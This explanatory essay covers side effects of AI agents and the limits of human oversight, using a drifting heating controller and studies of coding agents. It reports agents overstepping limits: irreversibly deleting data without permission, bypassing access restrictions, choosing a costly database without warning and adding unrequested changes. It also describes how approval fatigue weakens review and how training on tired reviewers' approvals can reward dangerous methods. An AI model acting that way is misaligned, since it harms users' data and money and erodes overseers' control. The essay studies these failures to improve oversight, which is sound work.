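Suppose the flat has a box room where Ruth, Owen and Karim keep their suitcases. The radiator there has its own valve, and the controller learns that keeping the valve shut saves energy and brings no overrides. Mould spreads across the outside wall. Nobody sees it for three months, so there is no reaction from which the controller could infer a problem.

In January Karim fetches a suitcase and finds the mould. He scrubs the wall and writes to the landlord. The living room is warm enough, so he doesn't touch the dial. If he did, the controller would treat the change as a request for a warmer evening.

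A button for reporting damage wouldn't help much. Suppose that pressing it deducts 100 points from the controller's reward, and that the controller weights each quarter-hour at 0.999 times the one before (both numbers are illustrative). Ninety days contain 8,640 quarter-hours, and 0.999 to the power of 8,640 is about 0.00018. When the controller shut the valve in October, Karim's complaint would therefore have counted for less than 0.02 points, compared with 0.1 points for a single quarter-hour without an override.

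Some people notice other effects at once, but the controller doesn't register their reactions. Owen is cold every evening but never touches the dial, and the controller counts his inaction as approval. The woman in the flat below loses heat through her ceiling, so she pays more for heating. The provider could ask Owen, but it would have to realise that the neighbour was affected before it could ask her.

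### Subtracting points for change

An *impact penalty* is an attempt to discourage side effects without listing them. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with. This could be the state in which the agent started, or the one that would have come about if it had done nothing.
2. Measure how far the actual state deviates from the baseline.
3. Multiply the deviation by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from the reward for the task.

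In an illustrative case, a robot can cross a room by a short route that earns 6 points but breaks a vase, or by a long route that earns 4. The broken vase counts as a deviation of 5, and the long route causes no deviation. With a penalty of λ per unit of deviation, the short route scores 6 − 5λ and the long route still scores 4. The robot therefore takes the long route only if λ exceeds 0.4.

A very large λ can keep the robot from acting at all, because most tasks change something. If the long route scuffs the floor, for a deviation of 1, it scores 4 − λ. The robot then prefers the long route to the short one when λ is above 0.5, but prefers standing still, which scores 0, when λ is above 4. The designer therefore has to choose a weight between 0.5 and 4. Krakovna and colleagues tried a range of weights for their own method and kept the highest at which the agent still did its task.

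The second step needs a sensible measure of deviation. If the designer only counts the objects that have changed, moving a chair is as bad as breaking a vase. Another common approach rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state, but this fails when the task itself is irreversible. For example, an agent that has broken an egg to make an omelette can no longer return to its starting state, so this approach doesn't penalize it further for setting the kitchen on fire.

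*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might later want to bring about. Let n be the number of steps needed to reach such a state from where things are now, and n′ the number needed from the baseline. If nothing in the environment is random, the penalty for that state is

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 0.9, and suppose that getting flowers into the vase would take five steps from the baseline. That is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the robot has moved the vase and it would now take seven steps, the penalty is 0.11. If the robot has broken the vase, no number of steps will do, and the penalty is the full 0.59. The overall deviation averages these penalties over all the states.

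*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed, uses a set of extra goals in place of states:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The published method also rescales the sum. Because of the vertical bars, the formula penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve a goal as much as losses. It would penalize an agent for the new abilities it gained by collecting the keys to every room in a building, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses.

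The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. They assume that the agent will get a second, unknown task, starting from the state in which it leaves the first. The agent earns a bonus for how quickly it could complete that second task, averaged over every state that could be its goal. If it breaks the vase, it loses the bonus for every task that needs a vase. Unlike a reward for being able to return to the starting state, this bonus still gives the agent a reason to avoid damaging the kitchen after it has broken an egg. However, the method treats all goals as equally likely, so being able to put flowers in the vase counts no more than being able to put the vase in the bath.

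### Taking away somebody's lunch

When a person eats food, future tasks that involve that food become impossible. An agent that gets a bonus for keeping future tasks possible therefore has a reason to take the food away. A penalty for changes from the starting state creates the same problem, since the food was there at the start. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. It exists if an agent with no task could increase its bonus or reduce its penalty by departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing.

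Krakovna and colleagues address the interference incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that followed the default. The bonus for each goal becomes γ^max(n, n′), where n is the time the agent needs to reach the goal and n′ is the time the imaginary agent needs. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, n′ is infinite and the bonus is zero whether or not the agent snatches the plate. If the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived, n is infinite and the agent loses the bonus. They prove that this method removes the interference incentive when nothing in the environment is random. In that case, it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

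The method was tested in small grid worlds. In one, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent can take a longer path that knocks the dish off the belt. Another has a vase on the shortest path, a third has a box that the agent can push irretrievably into a corner, and a fourth is a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per run after training.

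| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the bonus exactly, which is possible only in tiny worlds. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent with a baseline took the sushi an average of 0.05 times per run, compared with 0.64 for the agent without one. The agent with a baseline still broke the vase 0.12 times per run, and in a puzzle with three boxes it left about one of them stuck.

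The starting point of the comparison also matters. Attainable utility preservation, as written above, compares each action with doing nothing *from the present situation*. Krakovna and colleagues show how this can fail, using an agent that has to leave the house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. If the agent looks ahead, it can predict the breakage, but it is then penalised for opening the door whether or not it closes it afterwards. Comparing with a world in which the agent never opened the door gives it a reason to close it. Under a step-by-step comparison, the damp box room in the flat would similarly count as normal from the day after the controller shut the valve.

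Whether the mould counts as a side effect depends on the choice of default. If the default is to leave the boiler off all winter, mould would have grown in every room anyway, so the controller has caused no extra mould. If the default is to hold every room at 21°C, the box room is a clear deviation. Krakovna and colleagues intend the default to describe what would happen anyway, good or bad, but leave open how to choose it.

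Even with a good baseline, a side-effect penalty can only cover what the agent represents. A controller that measures only temperature represents a dry wall and a mouldy one in the same way. The provider could install a humidity sensor, but it would have to anticipate damp to know that one was needed.

Owen's case is harder for these measures. Suppose the baseline is 21°C and the controller keeps the flat at 18°C all winter. It could warm the room again within an hour or so at any time, so almost every future state remains reachable and the relative reachability penalty stays close to zero. These measures track the loss of options, so months of discomfort that could have ended on any evening barely affect them.

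### A written reward as evidence

An alternative is for the agent to doubt the reward it was given. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and it says little about situations that never occurred to her. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a calculation. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, much as the flat's controller treats a turn of the dial as evidence about Ruth:

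P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

Here w̃ is the list of weights that the designer wrote, such as the reward for reaching a target and the penalty for crossing grass. The list w is a candidate for what she really wanted. φ̃ records how much grass, dirt and so on an agent crosses when it follows w̃ in the environment she had in mind. The product w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is what she wanted. As before, β is how reliable the agent takes her to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the rewards she could have written.

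In one example, Alice designs a robot for a world of grass and dirt paths, and the robot then encounters lava. Her test world had no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava does not affect the product. Every possible weight on lava therefore remains as likely as it was before she wrote her formula. A robot that takes the formula literally treats the missing penalty as indifference to lava, whereas this one remains uncertain how she values lava.

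A robot's uncertainty about the reward for lava may not change its behaviour if it plans for the average. Suppose, for illustration, that the short route crosses one square of lava and otherwise earns 6, while the long route avoids lava and earns 4. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the short route still averages 6, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest reward under the worst plausible weight. The short route then scores −4, so the robot takes the long one.

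In simulations where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward, even when it had no lava detector and could only detect that some readings differed from those for grass, dirt or the target. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as one of those three known terrains. The behaviour used to infer the reward was then planned from the labels instead of the raw readings, which made it harder to infer a reward that matched the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of things the robot can observe.

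With this approach, the controller in the flat would detect when conditions differ from those in which the provider tuned its formula. If every test home had people living in every room, a room left unheated for three months would be unfamiliar, even if the controller has no information about mould. It could keep the box room about as warm as the rooms in the tests, or ask somebody. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious also avoids new things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Similarly, the controller would keep heating a dry cupboard. Its caution would not help Owen either, since people in the test homes presumably wore jumpers too.

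### Moving the rug

People can also change the surroundings so that the agent's behaviour does less damage. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The robot's model does not include rugs. Covering the rug is easier than revising the model, which may require sending the robot back to its manufacturer.

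Their procedure alternates between the robot and the user. The robot works out the best way to do its task and shows the user some sample runs. If the side effects exceed what she will tolerate, she picks the rearrangement with the highest value of

(side effects before − side effects after) − cost of the rearrangement

The robot plans again in the changed surroundings. If it can no longer do its job well enough, the person undoes the change and tries the next option.

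In simulation, the user needed at most five sample runs to find a change to the environment that prevented the damage and left the robot's behaviour as it was. When the user instead gave feedback by disapproving of individual actions, and the robot simply stopped taking them, the damage hardly fell, because the robot often switched to something just as bad that she hadn't yet ruled out. Letting the robot generalise from her disapproval helped, though not as much as moving things.

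Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also asked people whether they would act to reduce such side effects. They recruited 500 people online, invited 300 who were over 30, and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios. In the first, a household robot splashed the wall while cleaning the floor. About 77% said they would tolerate this, and 74% said they would put up a protective sheet. Of those, 64% would pay $10 for it. In the second, a self-driving car drove fast over potholes, and 92.5% said they would install a sensor that slowed it down, with 62% willing to pay $50. These are questionnaire answers about small nuisances, so they probably overstate how many people would actually take these steps.

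Shaping also requires somebody to have noticed the side effect, and the original problem with the box room was that nobody had. Once Karim has found the mould, he can put a dehumidifier there without the provider's help. But he would be paying to undo the effects of the landlord's savings, even if he might later claim compensation.

When reward is inferred from reactions, people who adapt to a side effect also signal it less, a problem absent from the example of the robot and the rug. Suppose Ruth buys an electric heater for her desk and stops turning the dial. The controller records fewer objections and lowers the temperature again, which makes Owen colder. Owen's jumper has already been having the same effect on a smaller scale, because he objects less when he wears it.

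### Agents that do the job and damage something else

The best recent evidence on side effects comes from agents that write software or operate a computer. These agents act on written instructions, and none of the four studies below involves a reward inferred from people's reactions. The results are therefore relevant to how often capable agents cause side effects, but they provide no direct evidence about learning from feedback.

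Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected problems that developers had reported with 13 coding models and tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models narrowed 16,586 reports on the software platform GitHub down to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 of these as real safety failures during ordinary work. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical in severity. In 134 cases the agent irreversibly destroyed data, code or files without permission, and in 100 it bypassed an access restriction. More than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or during setup and configuration.

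A side effect can surface months after the agent acts. In one of the reports, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud storage for a small set of test data. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and gave no warning. Any approval the developer gave that day would have been sincere, but given without knowing the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

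These numbers don't measure how often agents cause damage, because Al Hasan and Biswas don't know how many tasks went well. Their collection also unavoidably leaves out any side effect that nobody has noticed yet.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for ordinary instructions that lead an agent to cause harm. They took 66 harmless computer tasks and had a language model write 361 slightly altered instructions, each of which still had to read like something an ordinary user might ask. If an agent carried out an instruction without doing harm, the model reworded it and tried again, up to ten times. In one case, while creating an account with restricted access as instructed, the agent turned on password logins for the entire machine.

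The search found harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for up to 72.5% of the instructions that involved the operating system and 60.8% of those that involved several applications. These figures include only tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs with the original wording. Three researchers checked a sample of the cases flagged by the automatic evaluator and confirmed 79.5%, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. The rates measure how often a persistent search succeeds, and an ordinary user would meet such failures far less often. The wordings also caused harm with other models. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed wordings to seven other agents, and each agent did harm on 35% to 54% of them in at least one of three attempts.

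Unlike these two studies, *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether the agent had done what the user asked. It uses the term *harmful success* for completing the task while causing damage. Each task has two hidden programs that inspect the files afterwards. One checks whether the agent completed the task, and the other checks for one specific kind of damage. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and won't add them twice if it runs again. The agent prevents the repeat by emptying the first file, so the merged file is correct but the original is lost.

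| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and did the damage | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| All four | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

These aren't everyday rates either, because Chen and colleagues kept a task only if a weaker agent had already completed it and done the damage, and then selected the 150 best examples out of 1,046. The table does show that more capable agents often do damage on the same tasks. Some of the tasks may also be unfair. Human reviewers checked 25 of the 150 and judged four invalid, for instance because the user might have expected the supposed damage. If the same share of all the tasks (16%) were invalid and every one of them had counted as damage, the agents would still have done damage on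 about half of the valid ones.

A user who checked only the result would have been satisfied about 95% of the time. If an agent learned from that satisfaction, roughly six in ten of the successes it learned from would include the damage (58.2 out of 95.1).

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers less selective evidence. The study gave coding agents about 7,400 routine jobs from 115 real software projects, such as writing one function, deleting a file or running a test, and checked for changes that the job hadn't called for. The rates varied widely. When asked to fill in a function, the agent OpenHands, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, also altered the user's own description of that function in 59% of cases. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 2%. On jobs that only required running or testing code, OpenHands with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes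 to the surrounding system, such as installing packages, in 53% of cases, and Claude Code did so in 28%. All of these models date from 2025. Many of the changes were trivial, such as a reworded comment or a leftover test script.

Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem by adding written rules to the instructions, but this made little difference. The average rate across all 11 kinds of misbehaviour, some of which are plain errors rather than side effects, went from 12.8% to 13.0% for an agent called smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% for OpenHands. The rates fell to 6.1% and 12.3% when another model picked a few rules and special-purpose tools for each job, such as a tool that can edit only the body of one function. This is similar to covering the rug, because the agent's general habits stay the same but it has fewer ways to do damage. The improvement was smaller in OpenHands partly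 because the agent could still use its ordinary file editor and command line to change files that nobody had asked it to touch.

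## Human oversight of the changes

Restricting a coding agent's tools prevents some damage, but people still have to decide what an agent may change and check what it has done. *Oversight* is people's ability to see, judge, stop and reverse what a system does. In the flat, people could oversee the controller's decision to shut one valve, its standing permission to choose any temperature between 17°C and 22°C, a software update that alters how it chooses, or how the flat has changed since the controller was installed.

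| What people oversee | Approval beforehand | Monitoring | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single change | Can stop the change before it has any effect | Shows whether the expected result followed | Often easy, but some effects remain |
| A class of permitted changes | Settles many cases at once, including some that nobody pictured | Shows how often and how far the agent uses the permission | Withdrawing the permission stops only future changes |
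| An update to the model | Allows tests of the old and new versions on the same cases | Shows whether the new version behaves in use as it did in tests | Restores the old version, but not what the new one has altered |
| The accumulated difference from the starting environment | Works only as a limit set in advance, since nobody ever proposes the total | Needs a record of the starting state and the same measurements since | Gets harder as people adapt and later changes build on earlier ones |

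Cursor, for example, oversees updates to its coding agent by testing each version before release. These tests can detect a worse model, but they don't cover the code that earlier versions have left in customers' projects.

Reopening the valve in the box room takes a moment, but it doesn't remove the mould from the wall. Other changes can't be undone at all, such as burning gas, deleting the only copy of a file or leaving Owen cold for a winter. Monitoring can limit how often these happen, but only prior approval can prevent the first one, so reviewers should spend most of their time on changes like these.

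Programmers can easily inspect and undo most edits to their code because version control stores its earlier states, but changes to a flat have no equivalent record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting where an automated check replaces most of the coding agent's requests for permission. The agent can edit files inside the project without even that check, partly because users can review the edits through version control.

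### A limit on each step and a limit on the total

In the drifting flat, the temperature fell from 21°C to about 18.3°C over 100 steps because the controller slightly favoured saving energy and the occupants adapted. Suppose the landlord requires the controller to request approval before moving the setpoint by more than 0.2°C in one step. The controller would never have to request it, because its first and largest step is 0.1°C and later steps shrink to 0.025°C.

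Now suppose the agent must ask before the setpoint moves more than 1°C from the original 21°C. From about step 10, the total fall after n steps is very nearly 0.1875 + 0.025n °C, which is 0.99°C at step 32 and 1.01°C at step 33, so the agent must ask at step 33. The occupants then prefer about 20.2°C. Going back to 21°C would make the room roughly 0.8 degrees too warm for them, compared with 2.4 degrees after 100 steps.

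The limit works only if it is measured from a fixed starting point. The setpoint never falls by more than about 0.94°C in any 30 steps, so a limit of 1°C on the change over the previous 30 steps would never trip. A limit of 1°C on the gap between the room's temperature and the preferred temperature would never trip either, because that gap never exceeds 0.25°C.

When the limit trips, someone has to find out whether the change is a bad one. The landlord might learn that all three tenants are happy at 20°C and make that the new starting point. This is reasonable, but it allows another degree of cooling before anyone has to check again, so he should also keep the original figure. A temperature limit also won't detect other problems, such as damp.

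### If a person approves every change

Limits on the total might seem unnecessary if a person approves each change, since people would then control what happens to the environment. That argument has four premises:

1. The person sees the change.
2. She understands what it will do.
3. She is free to refuse it.
4. Her approvals add up to control of the environment.

Suppose Ruth gets a notice that the living room will go from 18.4°C to 18.375°C. She sees the new setpoint, but nothing about the box room or the neighbour's heating bill. If only the landlord gets the notices, she doesn't see the setpoint either.

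With a coding agent, the difficulty is more often the amount of material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who has to follow the agent's plans, written reasoning, choice of tools and output, all of which the agent produces faster than anyone can review. A summary by the agent would be shorter but may not match what the agent did, so the paper recommends checking such summaries against the raw log of its actions.

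People may not take in what a change would do, even when the whole change is on the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

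Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, though testers who click quickly may also get through more requests and so make up more of the later group. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to stop asking users about each action, and people probably take more care with their own code than with a researcher's. But even if owners refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

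In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the same post. The company had earlier reported 93%. Such a high rate could reflect careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The experiment is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer in every case.

Mitchell and colleagues connect results like these with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and with a slower loss of skill. They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more industrial automation does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are needed. In research they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that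 code was correct if it passed its tests.

The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" covers both a decline in attention over a session and a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment directly supports the decline in attention. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. Much of it concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation, or relies on people's own accounts of their work, so it can't establish how much skill someone loses by supervising an agent for a year.

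Whether a person is free to refuse a change depends on what she would lose by refusing. A developer who rejects a command delays her own work. In the flat, the landlord gains from every reduction in heating, so he has little reason to refuse one, and if only he can refuse, the tenants have no say. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not benefit from approval, and that employers drop output targets that penalise careful checking. An overseer who can't realistically refuse may still be blamed when something goes wrong.

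People also avoid the effort of deciding by giving permission in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. These users now approve classes of changes, often very broad ones, instead of approving each change.

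Suppose, though, that the first three premises hold completely. Ruth sees every step, knows what it will do to the room and can refuse without any downside. She would probably still approve all 100 steps, because she couldn't feel the difference any single step made, and the flat would still end up at 18.3°C.

A theorem in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) can be used to calculate how far good step-by-step oversight can go wrong. An overseer, in practice a program written by someone who knows the task, can block any action before it takes effect. The overseer estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, with an error of at most β. It blocks every action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that situation.

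This rule never blocks the best action, because at worst the overseer rates that action β too low and another β too high, and the rule tolerates a gap of 2β. A permitted action is at most 4β worse than the best one, since the same two errors can add 2β to the tolerance. If β is 0.5 points, a permitted action is at most 2 points worse.

Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's policy as a whole, but their proof establishes it only for a single decision followed by ideal behaviour. An agent can repeat the same permitted mistake at the next step. If it loses 4β every time, its total loss is 4β ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the total is 20 points, even though the overseer met all the theorem's requirements. The theorem also requires estimates of long-run value, which Ruth doesn't make because she judges each step by how the room will feel tonight.

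People can approve every change an agent makes and still end up with an outcome that nobody would have approved. To control the outcome, somebody also has to compare it with the starting point.

### Approvals that train the agent

If the provider uses approvals as reward, a tired reviewer also affects later versions of the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that starts when the reviewer tires and approves plans that sound fluent. Training treats her approvals as successes, so the agent produces more confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These are harder to check properly, so her review gets worse.

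Reviewer fatigue could change which method training favours, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent can do a job by a safe method, which produces a finished result 80% of the time, or by a dangerous method, which does so 90% of the time. An approved result earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The reviewer approves every safe result. The completion rates are illustrative, but the rates at which she catches the danger come from Anthropic's experiment.

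| Reviewer | Safe method, average reward | Dangerous method, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early in a session, catches 17% | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75 |
| After 50 or more requests, catches 5% | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 |

The overseer's approvals favour the safe method early in a session but shift to the dangerous one as she tires, even though the agent has done nothing to tire her. An agent that learned to tire her would earn even more reward, which would make this a case of influence as well as a feedback loop.

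Mitchell and colleagues infer this loop from its parts and have not measured it in a deployed system. The parts are fairly well supported. Kongsilp's shopping models got worse after learning from polite thanks, and the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned behaviour that harmed simulated users but won their approval. But nobody in either experiment was reviewing an agent's actions for safety. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using approvals for training only after checking them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

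### What better review could do

Defenders of human review can reply that dozens of small requests an hour are a bad test of it, because people behave differently when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect harm, but it does suggest that they read the plans.

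Many of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose follow from this. The agent could finish a whole unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so that the reviewer judges related ones together. Software could check whatever doesn't need judgement. Before a serious step, the reviewer might have to record her own view without seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Employers could limit the length of sessions, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI, so that they don't forget how to do it.

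In the flat, the tenants could each write down a preferred temperature before the controller proposes one. Once a month, they could compare all its changes with the figures from before it was installed. Reviewing changes in batches also shows the total change, provided the tenants compare against those original figures and not just the previous month's.

Reviewers can also be tested with planted errors. The monthly list could include a few proposals that no sensible tenant would accept, such as keeping the living room at 12°C, and the controller would never carry these out. This would measure how often people object to changes they don't want, which is missing from the flat's override log. Suppose that over several months the tenants catch 5 of 20 planted errors and reject 6 real proposals. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and the tenants reject nothing good, there were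 about 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 bad proposals, and about 18 of them got through. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, and these results would be consistent with anything from about 12 to 69 bad proposals.

A classifier can also review an agent's actions automatically. Anthropic gave the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment to the classifier that now checks Claude Code's actions, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. The human testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, compared with the 16 or so expected if their mistakes were independent of the classifier's. Using both would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), so human approval adds very little to the classifier at this level of attention.

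Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and another model graded the harm. One clear advantage of an automated reviewer is that developers can retest it. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and others it had held back. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

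The classifier doesn't solve the problem of small steps, because it checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and lowering a room's temperature by 0.025°C is none of these.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that is already running. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The high rejection rate for plans may even be an early sign of adaptation, if users have learned where their attention matters.

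Mitchell and colleagues are more persuasive on the limits of better tools. An explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, and it can also raise trust in a wrong answer. No interface can help a reviewer who has been working for six hours or never knew the subject. The measures they propose also have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and recording how carefully employees review is a form of surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. Reviewers who know that their refusals are counted may start refusing things just to raise the count. Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research and added some new proposals, but they did not test the whole set. The case for larger units of review and for automated checks is already good, but it is not yet known whether the full programme keeps people competent over several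 years.

### What the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. A controller that only sets the temperature in one flat would probably not qualify, but an agent that assigns shifts or manages a power network might.

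The oversight rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the EU Council's statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The amendment also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and lets the European Commission set equivalent requirements under the machinery rules.

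Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and "substantial modifications", and monitor the system in use. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a substantial modification is a change to the AI system itself that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. Seventy small reductions in the flat's temperature would not count, however much they changed the flat, because they would not change the AI system.

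The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider might decide that it needs to log the room's humidity to identify a health risk, or it might log every command the controller sends and nothing about the walls. Article 12 does not explicitly require a record of the place's condition before the system was installed.

The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system "in a safe state". This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so mould would be relevant if the system were high-risk.

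The powers that Article 14 lists all concern the system and its output. Reversing an output might mean cancelling the command to close a valve, which does nothing about mould. Stopping the controller halts the drift at 18.3°C, but the tenants are already used to that temperature. The article doesn't mention a check on the total change, although it requires measures in proportion to the risk, and a regulator could read that as including such a check.

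Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. A warning at the start of the session, for example, would not have reduced the number of requests Anthropic's testers had to answer.

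The rule closest to this subject is Article 15(4), again in the Commission's text. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must remove the risk of feedback loops or keep it as small as they can, and must take suitable measures against any loops that arise. The article describes these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

It is debatable whether this covers the drifting flat. The controller's output influences its later input, because the occupants come to prefer what it gives them. But the controller estimates their preferences correctly at every step, so a provider could argue that its output isn't biased. A regulator could answer that a constant pull of a tenth of a degree in the landlord's favour is a bias. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" when its model is frozen and only its stored notes change,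 as with the writing assistant that keeps descriptions of its user's preferences.

The same paragraph requires systems to be resilient to errors and faults in the environment in which they operate, but it doesn't cover problems that a system causes in that environment. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should report serious incidents, which include serious damage to property or the environment. These reports come only after the damage has happened, and a slow change may never produce an incident to report.

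### Approving a range of updates in advance

US medical regulators have a developed procedure for approving updates to a learning system before anyone has made them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, explains it in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is guidance and not binding law. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device that uses AI. The plan has three parts:

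- the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods by which it will develop, test and introduce them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the modifications it describes without a new submission for each one. When the FDA published a draft of this guidance in 2023, it said that plans could include changes the software makes automatically, which might adapt a device to a particular hospital or patient.

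A sensible response to approval fatigue is to have experts examine a whole range of updates once, with time to think, and set the tests that each update must pass. This approach suits a device whose manufacturer can say in advance how the device will change, but it works much less well for open-ended learning, because nobody can describe the modifications beforehand.

US law also keeps the original version of a device as the baseline for comparison. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the existing device has a change plan, the federal statute on such plans, published on govinfo, allows comparison only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a device could change under its plan, a second device could claim equivalence to the changed version and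 then change further under its own plan, and so on. This is like comparing the flat's temperature with 21°C rather than with last month's temperature.

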